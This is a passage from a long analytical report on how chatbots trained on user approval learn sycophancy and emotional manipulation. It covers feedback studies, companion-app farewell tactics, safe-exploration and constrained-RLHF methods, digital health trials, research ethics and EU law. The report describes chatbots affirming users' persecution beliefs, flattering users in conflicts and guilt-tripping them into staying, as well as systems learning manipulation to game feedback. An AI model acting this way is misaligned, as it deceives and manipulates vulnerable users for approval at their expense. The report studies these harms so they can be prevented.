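The danger depends on whether real users approve of replies that leave them worse off. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Their study, *Who's in Charge?*, from Anthropic and two partner institutions, calls a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead someone to a false view of reality, to moral judgements that aren't their own, or to actions that don't fit their values.

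A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, a distorted view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of them, or about one in 1,300. In one group of severe cases, the chatbot agreed with users who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe problems of any kind were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in those about software development.

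Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of potential disempowerment, the share of positive ratings was higher than for rated conversations overall. The pattern held across subject areas, so it doesn't just reflect higher ratings for personal topics.

Ratings depended on whether users noticed the harm. Conversations in which users showed signs of regret, for instance after sending a former partner a message the chatbot had drafted, got far fewer positive ratings than average. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, still rated their conversations better than average. Ratings can therefore help a company detect harms that users recognise before they rate, but training on those ratings can also reward the chatbot for harms that users never recognise.

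These ratings are limited evidence because they come only from users who chose to leave a rating, they cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. The study classified about one conversation in 300 as showing severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Disempowerment was more common when users were vulnerable. But the main analysis doesn't compare approval from vulnerable users with approval from others, so it can't show whether a learning system would treat the two groups differently.

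Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select replies from larger and larger samples. The share of selected replies that were disempowering hardly changed as the samples grew. The reward model didn't favor disempowering replies, as users apparently did, but it didn't penalize them either.

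Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a reply from differences between the people who receive it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Those who got a sycophantic version were 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, which is consistent with the higher ratings mentioned earlier.

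In the terms used earlier, the sycophantic reply had a higher r and, assuming it was right to repair the friendship, a lower b. The effects persisted after the researchers allowed for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. This suggests that a learner could gain from sycophancy with most people, without searching for a vulnerable few. Still, the participants reported intentions after one conversation about a fairly minor dispute, and the study didn't follow what happened to their friendships.

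In a separate experiment, a friendly, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends; the harm came from the content of the replies. This is mildly reassuring about Meta's use of heart reactions, which seems mainly to have changed its assistant's tone.

People may also know that flattery isn't the best advice. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who chose to continue with the affirming chatbot were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Asking users whether a chatbot was useful might therefore give a company a different result from counting how many came back.

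### Farewell messages that keep people talking

Companies that make companion apps have a particularly strong commercial interest in the moment when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

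They then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people engaged up to 14 times as much when the chatbot used one of the tactics as when it replied with a neutral farewell. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, but enjoyment did not, and some people stayed to object. The tactics also made users feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

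A system rewarded for continued conversation would count all of those extra messages as successes, including the angry ones. Rewarding heart reactions had the opposite effect on Meta's chatbot, which said goodbye too soon. The same user at the same moment can therefore train a system to prolong the conversation or end it, depending on which reaction the company rewards.

The study shows that the tactic works and that apps use it, but not that a learning algorithm discovered it. Someone at a company could have written instructions for a clingy character, the underlying model could have imitated the many fictional lovers who beg each other to stay, or the tactic could have come from training on engagement. Outsiders can try to infer an app's response policy from its replies, but they would need the training records to learn where that policy came from.

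### The case for live feedback

Companies have reasons for using live feedback besides keeping people online. Han and colleagues point out that expert raters follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of ordinary users. Jin and colleagues add that raters judge isolated questions, while a real user knows what they were trying to do and whether the answer helped. A company's budget also limits how much data it can have rated, while user feedback grows with use.

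Training on live user reactions has some clear benefits. Conversations with real users helped the CharacterFlywheel team find that the chatbot often answered Hindi messages in English. After targeted training, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75 percent to 1.5 percent. The chatbots also became less likely to refuse harmless requests and to lecture people, which a company focused only on safety might not notice as faults. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real use reveals subtle problems that its tests miss.

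Corrections may be safer to learn from than approval. When a user writes "answer in Hindi", staff can check whether the reply was in the wrong language, but a heart on a comforting reply doesn't show why the user liked it. Learning from corrections still has risks, since people also object to justified refusals and to honest answers they dislike.

Users disagree about sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns in about 9.5 percent of discussions, including fears that constant validation could lead people to cut off friends. Other users valued ChatGPT's affirmation as accessible emotional support. De Freitas has also published evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness. A rule that removed all warmth from chatbots would take support away from these people, some of whom may have little elsewhere.

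Talk of addiction also goes beyond the evidence. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found no proof of true attachment or addiction. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which people called Claude their husband or soulmate and dreaded losing it, but a transcript can't establish a clinical condition. A system can still learn tactics that work on people who have no such condition. Participants in the farewell experiments kept typing even though they weren't attached to the chatbot and many didn't enjoy the exchange.

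## Which limits on exploration protect vulnerable users?

Researchers have proposed many ways to make exploration safer, and we can test them on the invented companion app. In that app, 2 percent of users are vulnerable. They approve of the flattering reply B 80 percent of the time and the honest reply A 50 percent of the time, while everyone else prefers A. A limit protects the vulnerable users only if it stops the app from repeatedly giving them B.

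### Limits on lost reward

A conservative bandit explores without letting its reward fall too far below that of a trusted default. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, use the example of a fictional company, Zonlex, which wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point. After every round, the learner must satisfy

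total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total reward the default would have earned

with α = 0.1 for Zonlex. The gap between the two sides is the learner's budget. Before it tries an unfamiliar action, the algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be afterwards. If the estimate is negative, it takes the default action instead, which builds the budget up again.

Suppose the app runs this algorithm on its flagged users, with A as the default. Each honest reply adds 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 to the budget. Because the pessimistic estimate gives an untested B a value of zero, the app has to give nine honest replies for every early trial of B. It still collects 40 trials within 400 interactions with flagged users, which takes about half an hour, compared with almost two hours for epsilon-greedy. Once the app has enough data to estimate B's performance well, each flattering reply adds 0.35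 to the budget, seven times as much as an honest one.

The limit keeps B, the harmful reply, to at most 30 percent of the replies ordinary users receive, because they like B less and showing it uses up the budget. It does not protect vulnerable users, because B gets better feedback from them.

Later versions are stricter about when the reward may dip. The limit in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies to every round, but B passes that too, since 0.8 is well above 0.45. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) sets a minimum for each episode, because a learner with a cumulative limit can save up budget and spend it later on risky actions. According to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), going back to the default may not restore performance when actions have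 lasting effects. They do in the two-evening example, where a user who has become attached approves of honest replies less often than before.

All of these methods define safety in terms of reward, which makes sense for a company protecting its revenue. The same formula would protect vulnerable users if reward were based on users' benefit instead of their approval, but the company would then have to measure that benefit.

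### A separate limit on harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and harm apart. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the standard version for language models, Safe RLHF (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback):

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

Here d is the most harm the designers will accept. One model learns to predict which replies people find helpful, and a second, the cost model, learns which replies people judge harmful. Training then maximises

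reward − λ × (cost − d)

where λ acts as a price on harm. The price rises while the average cost is above d and falls while it is below.

This can stop B only if the harm labels come from somewhere other than the user's approval. A rater would also need to know enough about the user to see the problem, because "nobody understands you like I do" can look sweet in an isolated transcript.

Suppose the raters do see it, and count each B sent to a vulnerable user as one harm and everything else as zero. If vulnerable users get only B, the average harm over all users is 2 percent, so a limit of 5 percent allows it. Under a limit of 1 percent, half of their replies can still be B. The app also gains nothing by sending B to anyone else, because only vulnerable users reward it for B. An average limit can therefore concentrate the permitted harm on the people most susceptible to it.

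*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a variant that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. That should make it harder for many harmless replies to offset a few severe harms, but it doesn't restrict which users suffer those harms.

The obvious repair is a limit for each group g:

average cost in group g ≤ d, for every g

With a perfect flag and a limit of 5 percent, vulnerable users would get B at most 1,000 times a day instead of 19,500.

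A small group can have a low measured average by luck, so the limit needs a margin for error:

average cost in g + t × s / √n ≤ d, for every g

Here n is the number of labelled replies from the group, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t is about 1.7 for 95 percent confidence. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this kind of test to all users together. They set some prompts aside, train the model under a deliberately strict limit, and check the upper bound on the prompts they set aside. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the company can go back to its old model.

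In 30 runs with a small model, the new method never returned a model that broke the limit. With one run at each of five limits, ordinary Safe RLHF broke the two strictest, and the new method broke none. The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, which may miss real harm. It also assumes that people will keep sending the same kinds of prompts, which is doubtful for a product whose replies change how people talk to it.

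Limits on harm to a specific group need much more data than limits across all users. Chittepu and colleagues reserved 4,000 samples for the safety test in one experiment. If 5 percent of 4,000 replies were harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 5.6 percent. Only about 80 of those replies would involve the app's vulnerable users, and the same harm rate would give that group a bound of about 9 percent. Lowering the group's bound to 6 percent would take about 1,300 replies involving the group, or a random sample of 65,000 across all users. According to *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), an earlier method with guarantees of this kind is hard to scale to large datasets and may sacrifice a lot of performance.

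Still, this test errs on the side of caution. When a company knows too little about a group, the bound is high and the company doesn't release the new model.

### Staying within the limit during training

A penalty for harm usually lets a model exceed the limit on harm during training, because the penalty increases only after the harm does. This matters if real users talk to intermediate versions of the model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore require every version to stay within the limit, including slightly altered copies used only to gather feedback.

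The method adds the logarithm of the remaining margin (the distance between the current harm and the limit) to the quantity that training maximises. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound, so training pushes the model away from the limit. The method also deliberately underestimates the margin and never lets one update use more than half of it.

In a test on a language model with 3 billion parameters, 43.5 percent of the versions produced during training with a penalty-based method broke the limit, while none produced with the new method did. Helpfulness improved more slowly with the new method, rising from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the penalty-based method.

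Simulated evaluators supplied all the feedback. Although the training adjusted only eight numbers in the model, 300 updates required more than 100 million judgements, far more than paid raters could provide. The method also needs a starting model already known to be safe.

The bigger problem for the companion app is that the limit again applies to an average over users. The method can handle several limits at once, so a company could add one for each group of users, but the margin the method guarantees shrinks exponentially as the number of limits grows.

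### Staying close to a reference model

Engineers commonly penalise a model for drifting from a reference version. They usually measure drift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply with the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart. Chittepu and colleagues limit the average drift over all prompts, as does Safe RLHF.

That average barely rises when a change affects only a few people. If the reference version of the app gives everyone B 2.5 percent of the time and a new version gives everyone B 97.5 percent of the time, the drift is about 3.5. If the new version makes this change only for the vulnerable 2 percent of users, the average drift is 0.07.

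A penalty with a fixed weight w works differently, because it weighs drift against reward in each context. The best policy under such a penalty satisfies

odds of B = reference odds of B × e^(B's advantage / w)

B's advantage with vulnerable users is 0.3. They get B 34 percent of the time when w is 0.1 and 91 percent of the time when w is 0.05. A heavy enough penalty can keep B rare, but it would equally hold back a helpful new reply with the same advantage.

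*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) limits how many times more likely a new version can be than a safe reference to take a given action in a given context. With a cap of 2, no user could get B more than 5 percent of the time, however well they responded to it. This is one of the few limits that protect a small group without anyone having to identify it.

The method can leave vulnerable users unprotected because it chooses the cap based on average harm. It uses records from the reference version to estimate the harm a new version would do, then looks for the loosest cap that keeps the average within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the method would choose a cap of 39 from the app's records, which would let vulnerable users get B 97.5 percent of the time. A company that wanted to protect them would have to set a lower cap by hand or apply the tolerance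 to each group.

Limiting risk can improve a system's results. In Prinster and colleagues' experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit did so because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work. But a limit on how far a system can drift from a reference model also preserves that model's faults. If the reference model already flatters people, a system kept close to it will flatter them too.

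### Fewer trials and a shorter list of actions

If ε is cut from 5 to 0.5 percent, the app takes about nineteen hours to discover B's appeal instead of just under two. For a small app with 10,000 interactions a day, the time grows from 8 days to 80, which could give staff time to notice a problem. After the discovery, though, vulnerable users get B slightly more often, 99.75 percent of the time instead of 97.5.

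Ayiku and colleagues suggest adapting the amount of exploration to each user. They treat a user as saturated once more exploration no longer raises that user's engagement. This would spare people who are tired of novelty, but it wouldn't protect someone who responds to a harmful trial by engaging more.

A vetted list of actions is a much stronger limit, because the system can't try a reply that reviewers have kept off the list. It works better for prewritten notifications than for a chatbot that composes every reply.

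In the study protocol *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages*, a language model writes daily messages for people with alcohol use disorder, but the researchers vary only four components, such as whether the message includes a recommended recovery activity or adapts its tone to the person. That makes 16 versions, and each participant stays with one of them for 16 weeks. This prevents the study from drifting towards whatever a particular person finds hardest to resist, but it also means that someone who gets an unsuitable version is stuck with it for four months.

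Reviewers can also miss a message that is fine for most people but harmful to a few, such as praise for losing weight sent to someone with anorexia. The permitted list may therefore have to depend on the person's condition. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) says in a footnote that trials do this for actions with possible side effects, such as giving a drug. The companion app could rule out clingy replies whenever a user mentions a crisis, but only if it can recognise the crisis.

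### Hiding the cues

Hiding the late-night flag from the policy would stop the simplest version of the invented app from singling anyone out. But the favourite-colour experiment showed that a system can use other cues instead, and a chatbot has to read its users' messages, which may contain such cues. Deleting notes about vulnerability may also make a safety-trained model less careful with the people those notes describe.

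*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies a rule that leaves the cues visible but limits how sharply the policy can react to them. People with similar features must have similar chances of getting each action:

difference in the chance of B ≤ L × difference in features

Suppose the feature is the number of late nights in a week and L is 5 percentage points per night. If someone with no late nights gets B 2.5 percent of the time, someone with seven can get it at most 37.5 percent of the time. This is much better than 97.5 percent, and no one has to decide who counts as vulnerable.

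The rule slows good personalisation in the same way. It may also lead the app to give some unwanted flattery to people with three or four late nights so that it can give more flattery to those with seven. The designers also have to decide which differences between users count. If they leave out a feature that reveals loneliness, or treat a small difference in it as large, the rule becomes much weaker.

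### Exempting people in distress

Exempting people who seem distressed from random trials isn't enough to protect them. Suppose a detector recognises 80 percent of the app's vulnerable users. The other 20 percent still account for 4,000 interactions a day, so the app collects its 40 trials of B in about ten hours. It can then apply the results to everyone with similar habits, including the people it exempted. A useful exemption would also have to cover the learned policy and give distressed people replies that don't depend on what other users approved of.

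The exemption also stops the system from learning what helps vulnerable users. Suppose a third reply, C, urges the user to phone a particular friend tonight. Ordinary users find it intrusive, so the app drops it. Vulnerable users might benefit far more from C than from A, but nobody would find out because the app would never have tried C on them.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they leave the sickest patients out of a trial. Some digital health researchers have chosen to experiment on vulnerable people under tight restrictions, because the treatment is meant for them.

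### How digital health trials restrict their bandits

Many of these studies are micro-randomised trials. The review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* describes how such a trial repeatedly randomises each participant, often several times a day, to get a message or not. The probabilities are normally fixed, but a bandit can adjust them as data come in.

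*MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a bandit algorithm for 122 people aged 18 to 25 who regularly used cannabis. Twice a day for 30 days, it decided whether to send each person a message with a strategy for cutting down. It based each decision on the time of day, the person's recent use of the app, and whether they had just reported using cannabis. The probability of sending a message stayed between 20 and 80 percent, whatever the algorithm learned.

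The main purpose of such limits is statistical, although they look like a safeguard. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), which used limits of 10 and 90 percent in simulations, says that they make the data easier to analyse. If a system always sends a message in some situation, nobody can tell what would have happened without the message.

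Copying these limits in the companion app would be a mistake. With limits of 20 and 80 percent, vulnerable users would get reply B 16,000 times a day instead of 19,500. But ordinary users would get it at least 196,000 times instead of 24,500, because the lower limit would force the app to keep using a reply they dislike. Only the upper limit protects users from an action that might be harmful. Using both limits is reasonable in MiWaves because sending a message and staying silent are both acceptable.

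The Oralytics trial encouraged 79 people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth better. It rewarded its bandit algorithm for the quality of their brushing, measured by a sensor in the toothbrush, minus a penalty for messaging someone who had already received many messages. The penalty was larger for people who were already brushing well. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues included it because too many messages can make people stop paying attention or drop out, which wouldn't show up in the next brushing session.

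*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff monitored both trials for problems. A red alert meant a threat to participants or to the data, such as too many messages or a probability outside its limits. A yellow alert meant that the algorithm couldn't learn or choose properly. A green alert meant that staff had to document something for later analysis.

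The teams also planned what the system would do when it failed. If MiWaves couldn't produce a decision, it sent a message with a probability of 50 percent. The companion app should fall back on A instead, since the same rule would give people B half the time.

On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants without the algorithm registering the change, and one participant got the decision meant for another. The developers fixed this within a day. Later, the computer ran out of memory twice. Neither trial set off a red alert for too many messages or for probabilities outside the limits.

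These alerts show whether the software is working as planned, not whether participants are getting better or worse. The trials were also tiny by commercial standards. MiWaves made at most 7,320 decisions, about as many as the companion app makes in eleven minutes. MiWaves staff could read a daily summary of what each person had been sent, but a company with millions of users would have to automate that review.

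### Rewarding how people feel later

MiWaves rewarded its bandit for engagement. The reward was 0 when a participant ignored the app and 3 when a participant completed a check-in and had thought about or used a suggestion. Ghosh and colleagues say they assumed that more engagement would lead to less cannabis use. That is plausible for an app that gives advice on cutting down, but the same kind of assumption fails in the companion app.

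Other trials measure outcomes closer to the benefit. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, participants received either one of six kinds of supportive text or no text each day, and three hours later they rated their mood from 1 to 9. The protocol for *App-Based Smoking Urge Reduction Intervention for Young Adults* measures the urge to smoke, and actual smoking, 5 to 15 minutes after a message. A message that left people craving a cigarette would score badly even if they enjoyed it.

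The companion app could ask about mood the next day and use the answer as its reward, but it would detect harm slowly. Suppose B lowers a vulnerable user's next-day mood by 0.2 points on the 9-point scale, and answers typically vary by 2 points. Detecting the drop takes about 780 answers after the reply the app gives less often, and many more after the other reply. At 500 random trials a day, with 5 percent of people answering, collecting enough answers takes about a month, while the app needs less than two hours to detect that the same people approve of B.

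The people who feel worst may be the least likely to report their mood. Rewarding a system for reported mood also gives it an incentive to influence what people report, for example by getting them to expect less from their friends.

A slow measure may therefore work better as a limit than as the only reward. The company could use approval to choose among replies from hour to hour, but make no change permanent for any group until the slow measure shows that the group isn't worse off. New replies would then take a month or more to reach everyone. Many companies would dislike this delay, though it would be short by drug companies' standards.

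### When to stop an experiment

A trial also needs a rule for stopping early if it is hurting people. The usual rules are based on the average effect across participants. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated an experiment with 2,000 participants and a safety check halfway through. When the treatment harmed 10 percent of participants and had no effect on the rest, a standard test stopped the experiment less than 20 percent of the time, even if the harm was severe. If the harmed group were 2 percent, as in the companion app, the same calculation gives about a one in fifty chance of stopping.

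Adam and colleagues argue that an experiment should stop if it harms any group, even if it does no harm on average. Researchers seldom know the groups in advance, so Adam and colleagues' method, CLASH, uses machine learning to estimate how likely the treatment is to harm each participant, based on features such as age. The stopping test then gives more weight to the participants the treatment is most likely to harm. They prove that, with enough data, CLASH stops an experiment more often than the standard approach when the treatment harms only some participants.

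Much like a contextual bandit, CLASH finds a susceptible minority through whatever features mark it, but it looks for harm instead of approval. If it used thumbs-ups as its outcome, B would appear to help vulnerable users.

When companies delete cues to protect users, they also make harm harder to detect. Without any record of late-night activity, the companion app can't use that cue to target people, but its stopping rule can't use it to find the people being harmed either. It is better to keep such features away from the policy and give them to a separate monitoring system.

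An experiment can also stop for only the group it harms. In the companion app, this would be an easy decision because ordinary users flagged by mistake prefer the honest reply anyway. The decision would be much harder if a reply comforted most lonely people but made a few worse, because stopping it would take that comfort away from the rest.

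## What do research ethics and the law say about experimenting on users?

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether friends' moods affected what these users wrote. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in *PNAS* in June 2014. A month later, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief questioned how Facebook had collected the data (Verma, 2014).

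One experiment targeted posts containing a positive word, and the other targeted posts containing a negative word. Each targeted post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out whenever a user loaded the feed. Comparison groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the reverse effect. The largest effect was only a fiftieth of a standard deviation, and counting emotional words is a crude way to measure mood. As with Meta's average gains in chatbot engagement, the published figures don't show whether a small group accounted for most of the effect.

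Facebook also wanted to know whether emotional posts were more engaging. People wrote 3.3 percent fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts from their feeds, and 0.3 percent fewer when it hid negative ones. A recommender rewarded for activity could learn from that difference without measuring anyone's mood.

### The dispute over consent

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. The ethics board at Cornell University, where the two academics worked, decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023) cite the term "IRB laundering" (after the institutional review boards at American universities) for academics avoiding ethics review by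 working with a company.

Verma defended the decision to publish. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, the federal rules on human research. But those rules normally call for informed consent and a chance to opt out, and Verma was concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with either.

### Are untested changes any safer?

Defenders of such tests point out that companies change their products all the time, and that people rarely object until someone measures the effect. In an example from the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard (2015), a chief executive considers sending employees letters about how much their colleagues save. If everyone gets the letter, she can't tell whether it affected their savings, which might have changed anyway. If a random half get a version without that information, she can find out, but the employees may be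 outraged that she experimented on them. Some defenders call it the A/B illusion when people object to a test comparing two policies but would have accepted either one if the company had simply imposed it.

Facebook's ranking algorithm already selected which posts people saw, so there was no neutral feed for the experiment to disturb. This argument is a good defence of many A/B tests.

But the defence depends on the test measuring the outcome that matters. The executive measures savings, which is what her letter is meant to change. The invented companion app measures only approval, so its trials can't show whether the clingy reply does harm. The defence is also strongest when someone examines the result before the company acts on it, whereas a bandit acts on it automatically.

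### Experiments without an experimenter

In a conventional trial, a named investigator chooses the treatments, considers the risks and is responsible for the outcome. Engineers choose a bandit algorithm's reward and exploration rule, but the software assigns actions to users. If a chatbot writes its own replies, nobody has chosen the treatments either. The system may compare two ways of speaking to grieving people without anyone knowing about the comparison, let alone judging it acceptable.

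*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) applies three principles of research ethics to systems that experiment on users automatically: respect for users' autonomy, minimal risk, and a fair distribution of that risk. It argues that these systems pose unique risks that have received too little attention, and asks whether some common safeguards will work on them.

It is hard to judge from the random trials alone whether risk is distributed fairly. Under epsilon-greedy, every user of the companion app has the same small chance of getting a random clingy reply. The burden becomes unequal only once the app exploits what it has learned, so an ethics review limited to the random trials would miss most of the harm.

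### Can consent, review and a right to leave work?

With ε at 5 percent, the app makes 50,000 random choices a day, and someone who sends it twenty messages a day gets about one randomly chosen reply. Asking permission each time would be tiresome and would reveal which replies were tests. Similarly, the Petrie-Flom Center says of the letters that telling employees in advance would change their behaviour and badly bias the results.

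The other extreme is consent buried in the terms of service. *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* notes that companies usually study their customers without getting informed consent to the particular study. Chatbot users can't give truly informed consent at sign-up, because nobody yet knows what the chatbot will write.

A more workable option is to ask users to consent to a kind of adaptation, such as letting the app adjust its emotional tone based on what keeps them chatting. Users would then understand the policy without knowing which replies were trials. Polonioli and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for a consent tool like the one for website cookies, though people often click through cookie notices without reading them. In Straub's research, described in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, nearly 40 percent of users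 valued transparency most in social media experiments, more than chose any other factor, including the experiment's effect.

A right to leave, like an exemption for people in distress, has to cover the learned policy as well as the random trials. In De Freitas's farewell experiments, emotional tactics kept people typing after they had said goodbye, so a system rewarded for continued conversation could learn to interfere with the right to leave.

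Review boards can't examine 50,000 choices a day, but they could examine the rules for making those choices. They could ask which actions the system may take, what counts as reward, who monitors harm and when the system must stop. Companies don't have to meet the standards that apply to research institutions, and according to Polonioli and colleagues, their A/B tests rarely go through ethics review.

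Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, offer a formula that a board could use to compare possible tests:

value of a test = expected information − expected ethical harm − expected cost

The harm term is a weighted sum of harms such as unfairness and loss of privacy. They warn that averaging can hide how harm falls on particular people, and a limit on average harm has the same weakness. A board would therefore need separate harm estimates for groups likely to be vulnerable, and would have to update them as the policy changed.

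Just Tech's *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* goes further, arguing that adaptive algorithms cannot be tested for bias. Approval before launch is weak evidence about a system that will behave differently next month, but a board can still approve fixed limits in advance and require the company to come back for review when the system reaches one.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

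European law already restricts the manipulation that such learning can produce, whether or not anyone calls the process research. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when a technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

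The ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. Although it uses the word "purposefully", the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* state explicitly that no human has to intend the manipulation. One of their examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because these can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. Williams and colleagues' chatbot closely fits that description, so the ban can in principle apply to a harmful strategy that nobody designed.

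"Merely incidental" manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate measures against reasonably likely harm. The European Commission wants authorities to judge objectively whether a provider could have foreseen the harm. After OpenAI's public account of the GPT-4o update, a company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-ups would struggle to argue that sycophancy was unforeseeable.

The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle. Authorities can consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it builds up over time, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The guidelines' example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The small drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured would probably not qualify.

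Authorities would normally ask how the technique affects an average member of the targeted group. That test could miss a system that harms only 2 percent of its users. But the guidelines also let them consider specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised, and that test would suit the companion app better.

### Does the law protect lonely people?

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. "Exploit" has its ordinary meaning here. Authorities don't need to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, so a case under this ban should be easier to prove. But the ban covers far fewer vulnerabilities than the definition used so far in this report.

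| Situation | Does Article 5(1)(b) cover it? |
|---|---|
| Childhood or old age | Yes |
| Long-term mental impairment | Yes, as a disability |
| Temporary unemployment or heavy debt | Possibly |
| Loneliness | No, though Article 5(1)(a) may |

The European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. The same reasoning would presumably exclude distress after a sleepless night or grief. A temporary financial problem can therefore count as a vulnerability even though a temporary emotional one does not. A lonely adult would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), while a lonely child could also claim vulnerability due to age.

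Neither ban requires intent, but under the guidelines, a system that indirectly harms a protected group, such as one that accidentally disadvantages poor people because its training data is biased, does not automatically exploit them. Its provider may do so, however, by failing to correct the problem after learning of it and the likely harm. Targeting people through a close proxy, such as a low-income postcode, can also count as exploitation, but the make of someone's phone is too loose a proxy. Late-night messaging would be a hard case, because it may accompany either depression or shift work.

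Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have applied since February 2025, and national authorities gained the power to impose fines that August. No authority had announced a fine under either ban by the end of 2025. Under the guidelines, authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so high. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the bans mean.

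### The duty to look for systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks from their services at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover algorithms and any serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, for example by testing and changing their recommenders.

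This duty applies regardless of intent. If a recommender has learned to show diet videos to unhappy teenagers, the platform has to deal with the foreseeable harm. But the Act doesn't forbid such recommendations outright, and the platform is the first to judge how serious the risk is.

The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. This is closer to a real right to leave than an exemption from random trials would be, because it lets people avoid a policy personalised to them. But it helps only those who know about the option and choose it, and someone who enjoys the harmful feed has little reason to switch.

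The Commission has begun to enforce the Act against addictive design. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, in both cases partly over "rabbit hole" effects. In August 2024 it bound TikTok to its promise to withdraw a programme that rewarded people in the EU for tasks such as watching videos. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. A learned pattern that affects a small group is much harder to identify than a rewards programme, which is a visible feature that a company can remove.

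Many companion apps fall outside these duties because they have too few users or don't distribute other people's content. The AI Act's bans apply to them regardless of size.

### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

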